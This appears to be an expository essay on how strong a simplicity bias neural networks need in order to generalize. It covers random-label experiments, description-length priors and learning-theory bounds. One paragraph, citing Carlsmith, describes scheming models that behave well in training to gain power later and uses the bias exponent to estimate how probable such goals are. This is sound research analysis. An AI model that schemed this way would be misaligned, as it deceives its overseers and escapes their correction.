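# How strong a simplicity bias is needed to explain generalization in overparameterized networks

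## What is puzzling about a network that can fit anything and still generalizes?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one to sort images, engineers feed it examples with the right answers (the training labels) and adjust the weights in small steps, usually by stochastic gradient descent, until its outputs match the labels. But they want it to give right answers on images it wasn't trained on. The training error is the share of wrong answers on the training examples, and the test error is the share on new ones. A network generalizes when its test error is low too.

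Many modern networks are overparameterized, meaning they have enough weights to fit their training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. A function that fits every training label exactly is called an interpolator. An overparameterized network can represent vastly more interpolators that predict badly on new data than interpolators that predict well, yet training usually finds one that predicts well. A popular explanation is that networks have a simplicity bias, which favors functions with short descriptions. A single exponent expresses how strong this bias has to be to explain generalization.

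### The random-label experiment

Classical learning theory gives no reason to expect a network that can fit anything to generalize. Its central quantity is capacity, which measures how flexibly a class of functions can fit arbitrary labels. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain the main theorem, which says that training error is a reliable guide to test error for every function in the class at once exactly when the capacity of the class is finite. The guarantee weakens as capacity grows. Statisticians therefore looked for a class with enough capacity to capture the pattern but not so much that it fits the noise.

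Generalization in networks with millions of weights could still be consistent with the view that generalization requires limited capacity. Gradient descent might reach only a small subset of the functions the weights can express, which would make the effective capacity modest even if the nominal capacity is huge.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested that idea in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 training images in ten classes such as cats and ships, with a random one. They then trained ordinary networks on these labels, using the same settings as for the real ones. A small version of the Inception image network, with 1,649,402 weights, reached 100 percent accuracy on the randomly labeled training images but 9.78 percent on the test images, about what random guessing would score. When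 trained on the real labels, the same network also reached 100 percent on the training images, and it scored 85.75 percent on the test images.

Zhang and colleagues also found that random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor, and that the networks could fit images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, with almost 1.3 million training images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fit 95.20 percent of random labels without retuning. When trained on real labels with all the usual safeguards against overfitting switched off, it classified 59.80 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 as they prepared it, that is about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the Inception network they trained on it.

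Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why this rules out limited capacity. If training could reach only a low-capacity set of functions, training error would be close to test error whatever the labels were. With random labels there is nothing to learn, so test error has to be about 90 percent. Training error would then have to be high as well, but it was zero. Since the network and the training method were the same for the real labels, low capacity cannot explain the good score on those.

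All of this is ten years old, and researchers have since found the same behavior in other kinds of model, but they have not agreed on an explanation. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) still describes the reasons as unclear and sets out two rival explanations. One is that gradient descent itself steers towards solutions that generalize. The other is that such solutions fill most of the space of weights that fit the data.

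### How many functions fit

The puzzle becomes sharper if we count functions rather than weight settings, since many settings produce the same function. If a network outputs 0 or 1 on each of N fixed inputs, its behavior on those inputs is a string of N bits. There are 2^N such strings, each a different function. A training set that labels m of the inputs fixes m bits and leaves the other N − m free, so there are 2^(N−m) interpolators, functions that fit the training data exactly.

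Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, study a small case. Their inputs are all N = 128 strings of seven bits, so there are 2^128 functions, about 3 × 10^38. They train on 64 of the inputs and test on the other 64. That leaves 2^64 functions that fit the training labels, roughly 2 × 10^19. Exactly one of these is the target function f*, which gives the true label for every input.

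A learner that picks one of these interpolators at random has an even chance of getting each unseen label right. About 97 percent of the interpolators get between 24 and 40 of the 64 unseen labels right. One in about 26,000 gets 48 or more, and one in about 220 billion gets 58 or more. Mingard and colleagues include such an unbiased learner in their comparison, and it does no better than chance. With ten classes and 10,000 test images, the number of different functions that agree with all the training labels is 10^10,000, which is too large to picture.

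Every interpolator fits the training labels equally well, so the labels can't be used to tell which ones will generalize. Any preference for the ones that generalize has to come from the learner, and this preference is called inductive bias. By the "no free lunch" result, every learner does equally badly on unseen inputs when averaged over all possible target functions, so no inductive bias suits every target. The bias has to suit the targets that people actually give to networks, and the usual proposal is that those targets are simple.

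### What "simple" means here

The standard way to measure simplicity exactly is description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, written K. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (Shen, 2015) defines it using a fixed program that turns bit strings into other bit strings, as an unzipping program does. The description length of a string is the number of bits in the shortest input from which the program produces it. A function on 128 inputs is a string of 128 bits, so it has a description length too. The functions "always answer 0" and "copy the third bit of the input" have short descriptions, but a table of 128 coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than the table.

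The length of a description depends on the decompression program, or language. A general-purpose language can imitate any other if a translator comes first, so, as Shen shows, moving to such a language lengthens descriptions by at most the length of the translator, which is a constant. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that this guarantees little, although many authors take it to mean that the choice of language hardly matters. For any two fixed languages, the difference becomes negligible relative to the length of the strings as they grow, but for a fixed string, the difference can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages chosen. On tables of 128 bits, a translator of a few hundred bits would outweigh every distinction between simple and complex. Any claim about simplicity bias is therefore relative to a particular language.

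No program can compute K for every string, so experimenters use a substitute. Mingard and colleagues write out a function's outputs in a fixed order and apply a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which is low when the string often repeats earlier parts of itself. They report similar results with other measures. Sterkenburg finds the experiments interesting but objects to treating the substitute as a proxy for some universal simplicity. On this view, the experiments identify a bias towards one kind of compressibility, but don't explain why that bias suits the data.

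Few functions can have short descriptions, whatever language the descriptions are written in. There are fewer than 2^n bit strings shorter than n bits, so fewer than 2^n functions can have descriptions that short. Shen proves a matching lower bound for the infinite set of strings of all lengths, so the number with description length at most K is 2^K, up to a constant factor. For functions on N inputs, the working rule is that about 2^K of them have description length K, as long as K stays below N, so each extra bit doubles the number. Of the 2^128 functions in the seven-bit example, fewer than one in 268 million have a description shorter than 100 bits, so a function chosen uniformly at random will nearly always be close to the maximum complexity.

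### The prior and its exponent

Even before training, a network is more likely to compute some functions than others. The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f on all N inputs. Without any bias, every function in the seven-bit example would have probability 2^−128, and a hundred million random settings of the weights would almost never produce the same function twice. When Mingard and colleagues sampled a hundred million settings, some functions appeared repeatedly, especially simple ones.

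The bias exponent α says how fast the prior falls as descriptions get longer:

P(f) ∝ 2^(−αK)

At α = 1, each extra bit of description halves a function's probability. At α = 0.5, each extra bit divides it by about 1.4, and at α = 0 there is no bias. The formula is an idealization because two functions with equally long descriptions can have quite different probabilities in a real network.

A network can be strongly biased toward simple functions, taken one at a time, and still almost always produce complex ones, because there are far more complex functions. The level mass, P(K), is the total prior probability of all functions with description length K. Suppose each function's probability is proportional to 2^(−αK), with α = 0.5. Any single 20-bit function is then about a trillion times as probable as any single 100-bit function. But there are 2^80 times as many 100-bit functions, so their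 total probability is about a trillion times that of the 20-bit functions. Mingard and colleagues argue that networks generalize because α is close to 1. At α = 1, each extra bit halves the probability of a single function and doubles the number of functions, so P(K) stays constant.

### Generalizing at all, and generalizing better

Mingard and colleagues separate two questions about generalization that are often mixed up. The first is why a model with such high capacity generalizes at all. The second is why some models that generalize do so better than others, and how to improve generalization further.

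In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a plain, fully connected network with three hidden layers scored 52.39 percent on test images, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Inception scored 85.75 percent, and 89.31 percent when the training images included randomly cropped versions. All of these networks can fit random labels. Practitioners care most about the improvement from 52 to 89 percent, where architecture and tuning matter a great deal. The theoretical puzzle is already complete at 52 percent, because nothing about the plain network's capacity explains why it beats guessing by so much.

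The strength of the simplicity bias is proposed as an explanation of why such models generalize at all. It may do nothing to explain why Inception outperforms the plain network. Likewise, the few points gained from random cropping are very weak evidence about α. The question also applies beyond neural networks trained by gradient descent. Kernel machines, an older family of methods that amount to linear regression in a very large space, can also memorize random data and still predict well on real data.

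The exponent α also matters for forecasting the goals of AI systems. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers the argument that training might favor schemers, which are models that behave well in training to gain power later for their own goals. The argument is that so many different goals can motivate scheming that a schemer's goal can be simple. If the same exponent applies to goals, having a goal that is ten bits simpler multiplies a model's prior probability by about a thousand at α = 1, but by only 32 at α = 0.5.

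## Why would the bias have to cancel the growth in the number of functions?

Mingard and colleagues argue that a general bias toward simple functions isn't enough to make a network generalize. The bias "has to be the right strength", as they put it in the paper's supplement. On their account, the prior has to fall as P(f) ∝ 2^(−K), fast enough to offset the doubling in the number of functions with each extra bit of complexity. If the bias is even slightly weaker, with α below 1, they expect that the learner "will likely suffer from strong variance problems". High variance is a form of overfitting in which so many functions fit the data that the learner finds a different one with each new sample or random start, and nearly all of them predict badly.

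Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), two of whom also worked on the 2025 paper, made a less specific argument in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They argued that a function's probability is at most 2^(−aK + b), where K is the function's complexity, and a and b depend on the network and the complexity measure but not on the function. They also pointed out that complex functions are exponentially more numerous than simple ones, but their point was that a network does badly on most conceivable targets, which matters little if such targets are rare in practice. In the 2025 paper, the prior has to offset this exponential growth, so the exact value of α matters.

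### Counting the wrong functions that fit

The calculation below estimates, under some simple assumptions, when a simplicity bias becomes too weak to explain generalization. It is an original illustration. Mingard and colleagues don't calculate this threshold, and the figures that go with it aren't from their work either.

Take a domain of N inputs, m of which have binary labels, and a target function f* with a description of K* bits. Suppose that training picks an interpolator with probability proportional to its prior. Guess and check does exactly this by repeatedly drawing random weights until a network fits the training set.

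There are about 2^K functions of length K. A wrong function that has nothing to do with the target matches each label with probability one half, so it matches all m labels with probability 2^(−m). That leaves about 2^(K−m) wrong functions of length K that fit the training set. Each has a prior weight of 2^(−αK), leaving out a constant that is the same for every function. Together they weigh

2^(K−m) × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K − m)

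If α is below 1, this weight grows with K. It is greatest at K = N, among functions that are little more than tables of coin flips. The target is certain to fit the labels, and it weighs 2^(−αK*). It outweighs the longest wrong functions only if

m > αK* + (1−α)N

The term αK* is the cost of the target's own length. The term (1−α)N is the cost of having too weak a bias, and it grows with every input in the domain, whether or not the input has a label. At α = 1 the second term vanishes and the size of the domain stops mattering. This is the cancellation. The same condition can be solved for the exponent:

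1 − α < (m − K*)/(N − K*)

When the target is short compared with both m and N, the right-hand side is close to m/N, so α can be below 1 by at most about m/N, the fraction of the domain that has labels.

### A domain of 128 inputs, and one of a million

In the seven-bit example, N is 128. Let the target have a 20-bit description. The formula compares the target only with the longest wrong functions, but shorter ones can fit the labels too. The table therefore also gives the number of labels at which the target has as much weight as all the wrong functions combined.

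| Bias exponent α | Labels needed against the longest functions alone | Labels needed against wrong functions of all lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | about 27 |
| 0.9 | 31 | about 35 |
| 0.5 | 74 | about 76 |
| 0 | 128 | no number suffices |

With the number of labels in the last column, the learner has an even chance of finding the target. Each further label halves the weight of the wrong functions, so seven more raise the odds to 128 to 1. With α = 0, the learner would need the label of every input, leaving none to predict.

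Adding the other lengths makes the most difference at α = 1, where all 129 lengths carry the same weight. At α = 0.9, half the weight of the wrong functions lies within ten bits of the maximum length. The prior also shifts toward longer descriptions as α falls. Functions with descriptions of 64 bits or fewer hold half of the prior at α = 1, about 1.2 percent at 0.9, and one part in four billion at 0.5.

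These numbers are rather kind to a weak bias. Mingard and colleagues train on 64 of the 128 inputs, and with 64 labels a 20-bit target wins at any α above about 0.61. A 50-bit target needs an α above about 0.87. So on a domain this small, "slightly weaker" is harmless for simple targets and fatal only for fairly complex ones. (The lengths here are true description lengths. The Lempel-Ziv measure that Mingard and colleagues use in their experiments runs as high as 179 on tables of 128 bits, so its values can't go straight into the formula.)

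With a larger domain, α must be much closer to 1. Suppose there are a million inputs, 10,000 labels and a target of 1,000 bits. Then 1 − α must be less than 9,000/999,000, which means α must exceed about 0.991. The threshold is sharp. At α = 0.990 the wrong functions outweigh the target by a factor of roughly 10^300, and at α = 0.992 the target outweighs them by about as much. The number of labels needed rises from about 1,020 at α = 1 to about 101,000 at α = 0.9.

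How close the exponent must be to 1 therefore depends mostly on the ratio of unlabeled to labeled inputs, which is partly a choice. Mingard and colleagues distinguish functions only by their outputs on the training and test inputs. With 10,000 of each, N is 20,000 instead of a million, and the formula gives a threshold of about 0.53, provided that the prior on those 20,000 inputs has the same form. The threshold of 0.991 is for recovering the target on a million inputs from labels on one in a hundred of them, which is much harder than scoring well on a test set of ordinary size.

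### Where an exponent of exactly 1 could come from

If networks needed an exponent within 0.01 of 1 and had one, that would look like a coincidence unless something caused it. The usual candidate explanation is a theorem about random programs, which Mingard and colleagues review in their supplement.

If a general-purpose computer runs a program whose bits are chosen by coin flips, any particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L). An output whose shortest program has K bits therefore appears with probability at least 2^(−K). Leonid Levin showed in 1974 that longer programs for the same output add at most a constant factor, so the probability is 2^(−K) up to that factor. Here α = 1 without any tuning, because each additional bit of a program is one more coin flip that has to come out right.

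Valle Pérez and colleagues use a looser upper limit than Levin's, which doesn't carry over to a network with random weights because such a network isn't a general-purpose computer. They expect the looser limit to hold for any map that takes random inputs, has a short description, sends many inputs to the same output, is nonlinear, has many possible outputs and doesn't mainly produce pseudorandom ones. The map from weights to functions appears to qualify. It can be described by the instructions "read the list of weights, fill in the network, evaluate it on all inputs", which get only slightly longer as the network's inputs gain bits, while the table of a typical function doubles in length with each added bit. Once the inputs have enough bits, the instructions are much shorter than the table.

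But this doesn't settle the value of α. The slope a depends on the complexity measure, so it can be 1 in one measure and different in another. An upper bound also doesn't determine how far below it a function's probability lies. The theory makes an exponent near 1 a natural guess for networks, but whether they have one has to be measured.

### What "polynomial bias" can mean

A weaker alternative to an exponential bias is one that falls off as a power of K, such as 1/K². Whether it would be enough depends on whether the power law applies to the probability of each function or to the total probability of all functions of a given length.

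Suppose first that the probability of each function falls polynomially with its complexity K, as P(f) ∝ 1/K². A 20-bit function is then about 41 times as probable as a 128-bit one. But there are about 3 × 10^32 (2^108) times as many 128-bit functions, so nearly all the prior probability is on complex functions. By the same counting as before, the learner needs about 124 of the 128 labels to find a 20-bit target. In the million-input example, it needs all but about twenty of the million labels. Raising the power from 2 to 10 only reduces the 124 labels to about 103, so a polynomial bias in this sense is too weak to explain generalization.

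Suppose instead that the level mass falls as a power of K, so P(K) ∝ 1/K². The 2^K functions at level K share this mass, so each has probability proportional to 2^(−K)/K². Going from 20 bits to 21 multiplies a function's probability by 0.45, and going from 100 to 101 multiplies it by 0.49. Each extra bit still roughly halves the probability, as at α = 1, with a small additional penalty that fades as descriptions get longer. About 30 labels are enough for the 20-bit target, whatever the size of the domain. A bias that is polynomial in this sense works as well as the exponential one because it is the exponential one multiplied by a slowly varying factor.

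Something like that factor is unavoidable if descriptions can be arbitrarily long, because a constant level mass can't add up to 1 over infinitely many lengths. *Kolmogorov complexity as a hidden factor of scientific discourse* (2013) describes the universal prior for whole numbers, which uses a version of description length in which no program may be the beginning of another. This keeps the total probability finite. Most numbers n have a probability of about 1/(n (log n)^(1+ε)), for some small ε. A typical number n takes about log n bits to write down, and about 2^K numbers take K bits, so all the K-bit numbers together have a mass of about 1/K^(1+ε). This total falls only as a power of K, even though each number's own probability roughly halves with every added bit. A few numbers, such as a thousand, a million and a billion, are far more probable than their neighbors because they have very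 short descriptions for their size.

Power laws also appear when items are ranked. Zipf's law is the observation that a word's frequency in a language is roughly proportional to one over its rank, counting from the most frequent word. *Zipf's law and L. Levin's probability distributions* (2013) proposes that in at least some cases the law follows from Levin's distribution, with words ranked by increasing description length.

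If simpler functions are more probable, a power law in rank is exponential in description length, with the same exponent α. To see this, list all functions from most to least probable. Up to a constant factor, 2^K functions have descriptions of at most K bits, so a function of length K has a rank of about 2^K. A probability of 1/rank is therefore about 2^(−K), and 1/rank^α is about 2^(−αK).

Mingard and colleagues use a Zipf prior as a reference in their plots. For the seven-bit functions, it gives the function of rank r a probability of 1/(128 ln 2 × r), so the most probable function gets about 1.1 percent. Doubling the rank adds about one bit to a function's length, and the functions between any rank and its double together get 1/128 of the probability, so every length gets the same total. On a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, this prior is a straight line with slope −1. That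 slope corresponds to α = 1, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the line that the bias is "only a power law."

### If the exponent is greater than 1

A bias can also be too strong. Mingard and colleagues warn that complex functions then become hard to find, but they couldn't raise the bias of their networks much above its usual strength, so they have little evidence about the effects of a stronger bias.

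The counting argument alone shows little harm in raising α above 1. The level mass then falls as K grows, so the long functions no longer matter. The short wrong functions rarely matter either, because they are few. With m labels, usually no wrong function much shorter than m bits fits them all. A 20-bit target with 64 labels is therefore still favored at α = 2 or even α = 10. As α rises without limit, the learner returns the shortest interpolator, and Valle Pérez and colleagues call such a learner a perfect Occam algorithm.

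One drawback of a stronger bias is that complex targets become harder to find. In the seven-bit example, guess and check takes about 135 million draws to hit a 20-bit target at α = 1, and about two trillion at α = 2. A 40-bit target at α = 2 takes about 2 × 10^24. Real training doesn't work by guess and check, but if it favors the same functions as the prior, it may also have trouble reaching those that are so rare under the prior.

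The other drawback appears when the learner doesn't have to fit every label. A short rule that is right on most of the examples can then win over a longer rule that is right on all of them. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as minimizing the combined length of two descriptions, one of the rule and one of the labels given the rule. They predict that networks keep relying on simple shortcuts until there are enough data for the longer rule to shorten the description of the labels by more than it lengthens the description of the rule. In tests on partly synthetic data, the features that networks used changed in the predicted order.

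If a rule is 300 bits longer than a shortcut but saves a tenth of a bit per example, then at α = 1 the learner switches to the rule after 3,000 examples. At α = 2 each extra bit of length counts double, so it switches after 6,000. But Marty and colleagues also find conditions in which limiting the data protects a network from learning complex cues that are unreliable.

A strong simplicity bias is even riskier when the data are noisy. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) mentions work on Transformers, whose simplicity bias is so extreme that they fail to learn from some specially constructed noisy datasets.

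Too weak a bias requires (1−α)N labels, which grows with the domain, whereas the penalty for too strong a bias grows with the complexity of the target. If targets are simple and domains are huge, an exponent a little above 1 is therefore much safer than one a little below it.

### What the argument takes for granted

The threshold depends on four premises besides the assumption that training follows the prior. Each is open to question, and some accounts of generalization start by rejecting one of them.

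The count of 2^K is too high unless the network can express every function on the domain. The small network that Mingard and colleagues study, which has ten layers of 40 units, can provably compute all 2^128 functions of seven bits. A realistic network can't express every function on all possible images. The small Inception network from the random-label experiment has about 1.65 million weights. Stored at 32 bits each, they take up about 53 million bits, so the network can compute at most 2^(53 million) different functions, and none of these has a description much longer than 53 million bits. The doubling therefore stops at about 53 million bits, however many inputs there are. This doesn't weaken the requirement much, because with 53 million in place of N and 50,000 binary labels, α still has to exceed 0.999.

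The calculation also assumes that wrong functions agree with the labels only by chance, with an error rate of one half. In general, a function that errs on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability (1−ε)^m. A function that errs on one input in a hundred fits 100 random examples 37 percent of the time, so nearly correct functions are much more common among the interpolators than the calculation allows. They make the target harder to recover exactly but hardly raise the test error, so this is the premise to examine for anyone who thinks a weaker bias could be enough.

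The target has to be simple enough that K* is smaller than m. Otherwise, the right-hand side of the condition on 1 − α is zero or negative, and no exponent below 1 satisfies it. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that targets are simple. In the supplement, Mingard and colleagues note that for an ideal measure of complexity, half of all functions have the maximum complexity. A learner can do very well on simple targets without violating the "no free lunch" result by doing very slightly worse than chance on all of those maximally complex functions.

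The evidence that real targets are simple is indirect. The supplement cites estimates that the effective dimension is about 15 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and about 35 for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 numbers per image. The images' low effective dimension makes it plausible that the rule connecting them to labels is also short, but it doesn't measure the rule's length.

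The last premise, that a function's prior probability depends only on its description length, is the least accurate of the four. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) examines several maps that turn random inputs into patterns. The highest probability at each complexity falls exponentially as complexity rises, as the ceiling predicts. But many simple patterns are as rare as the most complex ones. In nearly all of the maps, the lowest probability is the same at every complexity. In one map, it was about 10^(−8) for complexities from 14 to 46.

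The same happens in networks. Mingard and colleagues tested a function on five-bit inputs whose output table is "1001" repeated eight times. It is about as simple as a function can be, yet it never appeared in a hundred million random draws of the weights. Parity, which indicates whether the number of ones in the input is odd, also has a short description, yet a trained network can do worse than chance on it. Mingard and colleagues argue that the total probability of such rare simple functions is small, but that doesn't help if the target is one of them.

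For a target like that, the relevant quantity is its own prior probability, not the average exponent. Nearly all of the prior lies on wrong functions, and each label removes half of it, so after m labels the target is more probable than all the remaining wrong functions combined if its prior probability is greater than 2^(−m). If probability depends only on length, this becomes the condition on α. Pakman and colleagues explain the benefit of simplicity bias similarly. In their account, a simple target has a relatively large prior mass, so random draws find an interpolator after relatively few trials, and the prior limits the learner much as a short list of candidate functions would.

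## What does learning theory strictly require of the prior?

The counting argument depends only on the prior probability of the target. Learning theory includes proved versions of the same condition, which bound the test error directly and don't involve description length or α.

### Counting functions, then weighting them

The simplest guarantee covers any finite set of functions. Suppose the training and test inputs come independently from the same source, and take a function that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. It fits m training examples by luck with probability at most (1−ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). If the set contains |H| functions, the chance that any of the bad ones fits is at most |H| times as large. To keep that chance below some small δ, it is enough to have

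m ≥ (ln |H| + ln 1/δ) / ε

With probability at least 1 − δ, every interpolator in the set then has test error below ε. Such results are called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) bounds.

For an overparameterized network, the formula requires far too much data. The small Inception network from the random-label experiment can compute up to 2^(53 million) functions, so guaranteeing at most 10 percent error would take about 366 million training images, but the network was trained on only 50,000. The required number is so large because the guarantee covers every interpolator in the set, including those that memorize random labels.

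The calculation gives every function an equal share of the permitted failure probability δ, but the shares don't have to be equal. Let P be any prior chosen before the training data arrive, and give the function f the share δP(f). The same steps then lead to

ε(f) ≤ (ln 1/P(f) + ln 1/δ) / m

for all interpolators at once. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, compare the choice of P to a bet that some functions are more likely to turn up than others. Functions with a high P(f) get a better guarantee than under equal shares, and functions with a low P(f) get a worse one.

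In the seven-bit example, take 64 labeled inputs drawn at random (with repeats allowed) and set δ to 5 percent. If the prior gives all 2^128 functions equal shares, the limit on the error is 143 percent, which rules nothing out. Under a prior with α = 1, a 20-bit function that fits the labels has an error of at most 34 percent. Under a prior with α = 0.5, the limit for the same function is 87 percent, which is too high to be useful.

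### How probable the training labels have to be

The weighted bound applies to one function at a time. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a learner that picks its function at random, and they limit its test error by how much of the prior fits the data. The quantity that matters is the marginal likelihood P(S), the total prior probability of all functions that fit the training set S. Valle-Pérez and Louis consider a learner that picks an interpolator with probability proportional to its prior. They prove that, except with probability δ over the training set and γ over the pick,

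−ln(1−ε) < (ln 1/P(S) + ln m + ln 1/δ + ln 1/γ) / (m−1)

When m is large, the last three terms in the numerator hardly matter. Since −ln(1−ε) is at least ε, the bound then implies that P(S) is at most about e^(−mε). If the prior gives the training labels a high probability, the test error has to be low.

Coin flips would produce the m training labels with probability 2^(−m). If P(S), the probability the prior gives those labels, is no larger than that, the bound allows an error of 50 percent, the same as guessing. The allowed error falls to 29 percent when P(S) is 2^(−m/2) and to 7 percent when it is 2^(−m/10). The bound therefore guarantees good generalization when P(S) is far larger than 2^(−m), though P(S) can still be tiny. For 10,000 labels and an error of about 10 percent, P(S) has to be about 10^(−458), compared with 10^(−3010) for coin flips.

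This also accounts for the random-label experiment. The same m inputs have 2^m possible labelings, whose prior probabilities add up to 1, so the average is 2^(−m) under any prior. At most one labeling in a thousand can be a thousand times as probable as the average. Random labels therefore almost never get a useful guarantee, while real labels may get a good one with the same network and prior.

P(S) is at least as large as P(f*), because the target always fits. It can be much larger, because it also includes the nearly correct functions that the counting argument left out. So the target can be very improbable as long as the functions close to it have enough total probability.

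For this kind of learner, a high P(S) is also nearly necessary. Suppose the learner predicts the labels one by one, each time using all the earlier ones. The probabilities it assigns to the correct labels multiply to P(S), so a very small P(S) means that it predicted many of them badly. Valle-Pérez and Louis use this to show that their bound exceeds the average error by only a constant factor if the test error falls as a power of the training size, m^(−β) with β between 0 and 1, as it typically does in deep learning. Under a further condition on the variance, the factor is 1/(1−β), which is 2 when the error falls as 1/√m.

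If the learning curve is not steady, P(S) can be a poor guide to final error. A learner that guesses on the first half of the labels and predicts the second half perfectly has a low P(S) but also a low final error. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) confirms that a higher marginal likelihood can give a stronger guarantee, but finds that the best PAC-Bayes bounds in deep learning have only a limited connection to marginal likelihood or to generalization.

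Valle-Pérez and Louis also tested their bound, using 19 architectures and five image datasets with the classes merged into two. For two small networks trained on 10,000 images, both the bound and the true error rose with the share of corrupted labels. Across architectures, the bound fell with training size at roughly the same rate as the error. The bound doesn't capture the effect of a network's width or the training algorithm. Valle-Pérez and Louis had to estimate P(S) with an approximation that treats the network as infinitely wide, so the computed values are not guaranteed upper limits on the error.

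### Guess and check as a search through a short list

Guess and check shows why P(S) can replace a count of functions. Each draw of random weights fits the training set with probability P(S), so the expected number of draws is 1/P(S). The labels determine only when the learner stops, so it has in effect searched a list of about 1/P(S) functions drawn without using the labels. Substituting 1/P(S) for |H| in the finite-class formula gives an error of about ln(1/P(S))/m, as before. If the prior gives the training labels a probability of 2^(−1000), a network that can express 2^(53 million) functions then generalizes like a class of 2^1000.

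One detail needs repair, because the length of the list depends on the labels. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, fix the length in advance by using the target's own prior probability. After a few times 1/P(f*) draws, the list almost certainly contains the target. The learner must have stopped by then, since the target fits any training set. A list several times too long costs little, because only the logarithm of its length enters the formula. They prove that guess and check has a test error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

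m > (ln 1/P(f*) + 3 ln 2/δ) / ε

They also show that the share of bad interpolators shrinks exponentially as m grows. Suppose ln 1/P(f*) is 1,000 and there are 20,000 labels. Then, for nearly every training set, interpolators with an error of at least 10 percent make up less than one part in 10^72 of the prior probability of all interpolators.

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the large volume of good solutions in weight space results from simplicity bias and is not a rival explanation. Whether an interpolator generalizes depends on the target as well as the training set. They therefore argue that, as a basic explanation, "good solutions have a large volume" is either tautological or ill-defined, whereas the prior is a definite property of the network.

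### Random circuits and narrow teachers

Applying these theorems to a particular model requires showing that P(f*) is large enough. Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, does this for logical formulas. The model is a large tree whose internal nodes are AND or OR gates and whose leaves are input variables or their negations, all chosen at random. The learner draws such trees until one fits the sample.

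Berchenko argues that because the learner chooses a random construction rather than a random function, it is misleading to count how many of the functions that fit a sample predict badly. An earlier theorem shows that a random tree on n variables computes a given function with probability at least ¼ × (1/8n)^L, where L is the number of gates in the smallest tree for that function. The learner therefore needs at most about 4(8n)^L draws to find that function. A function that is right on at most a share q of inputs fits s random examples with probability at most q^s. Multiplying q^s by the number of draws gives an upper limit on the chance that the learner ends with such a function. This limit goes to zero if L stays below a constant times s/log n.

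In Berchenko's illustration, which uses 784-pixel black-and-white images and a million labeled examples, targets can have up to around 350,000 gates. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because it omits the constants. Including them lowers the limit to about 79,000 gates for better-than-chance accuracy and about 12,000 for 90 percent accuracy.

Each gate multiplies the lower limit on a function's probability by 1/8n. For 784 pixels this costs 12.6 bits per gate, roughly what it takes to write the gate down. In the language of trees, simple functions are thus about as probable as they would be at α = 1. But the proof uses only the probability of the target. How the rest of the prior is spread over other functions makes no difference to it. (Berchenko's results on neural networks are separate and much weaker. The one about predictions after training assumes, among other things, that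 all training inputs are at right angles to one another.)

Buzaglo and colleagues prove a similar result for neural networks. They assume that a "teacher" network with few neurons per layer could have produced the labels. The learner, or "student", has the same number of layers but many more neurons in each. Every weight takes one of Q values, including zero, and the student's weights are drawn uniformly from these values.

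A student computes the same function as the teacher if some of its neurons copy the teacher's weights and the others have no effect. In a plain network, the surplus neurons have no effect if their outgoing weights to the copied neurons are zero. If every neuron also has an adjustable scale factor, as in many practical designs, setting that factor to zero switches the neuron off. The other weights of a switched-off neuron can take any value, so a huge number of weight settings compute the teacher's function, which makes that function probable.

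The quantity ln 1/P(f*) is at most ln Q times the number of weights that must take a particular value. Let d_l be the width of layer l in the student and d*_l its width in the teacher. With scale factors, the number of such weights is the sum of d*_l d*_(l−1) + 2d_l over all layers. Without them, it is the sum of d*_l d_(l−1) + d*_l. Both sums grow only linearly with the student's width, but without scale factors the teacher's width multiplies it.

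The table gives the number of examples that guarantee an error below 10 percent with 95 percent confidence for one case. The student has two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, and the teacher has two hidden layers of 10. Both networks have 100 inputs, one output and four possible values per weight.

| Basis of the guarantee | Weights that count | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| All functions of the teacher's architecture | 1,131 | about 15,700 |
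| Guess and check, student with scale factors | 5,112 | about 71,000 |
| Guess and check, plain student | 12,021 | about 167,000 |
| All functions of the plain student | 1,103,001 | about 15.3 million |

The student needs several times as many examples as a learner given the teacher's architecture, but far fewer than one would expect from its size. It is unknown whether real tasks have narrow teachers. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate how narrow a teacher would have to be for their formula to match the actual error of standard networks on ImageNet. For ResNet18, a common image network, they get a teacher with an eighth of ResNet18's width and about 241,000 weights. They can't check whether such a teacher exists, because ordinary training might fail to find it even if it does.

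They also show that the bias depends on how the weights encode functions. In their example, a computer reads a string of random bits as a program, stopping at the first "END" marker. Short programs then have high probability, because any bits may follow the marker. But if the learner draws uniformly from valid programs with nothing after the marker, short programs lose this advantage, even though the set of possible functions is the same.

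### A limit on the total error

A similar guarantee, older than deep learning, comes from Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of prediction that weighs all programs and updates the weights as data arrive. The proof is short when the labels contain no noise. Let the learner predict each label by averaging over all functions that fit the earlier ones, and charge it log₂ 1/p bits whenever it gave the correct label a probability of p. The charges add up to log₂ 1/P(S). Because P(S) is at least P(f*), the total can never exceed

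log₂ 1/P(f*)

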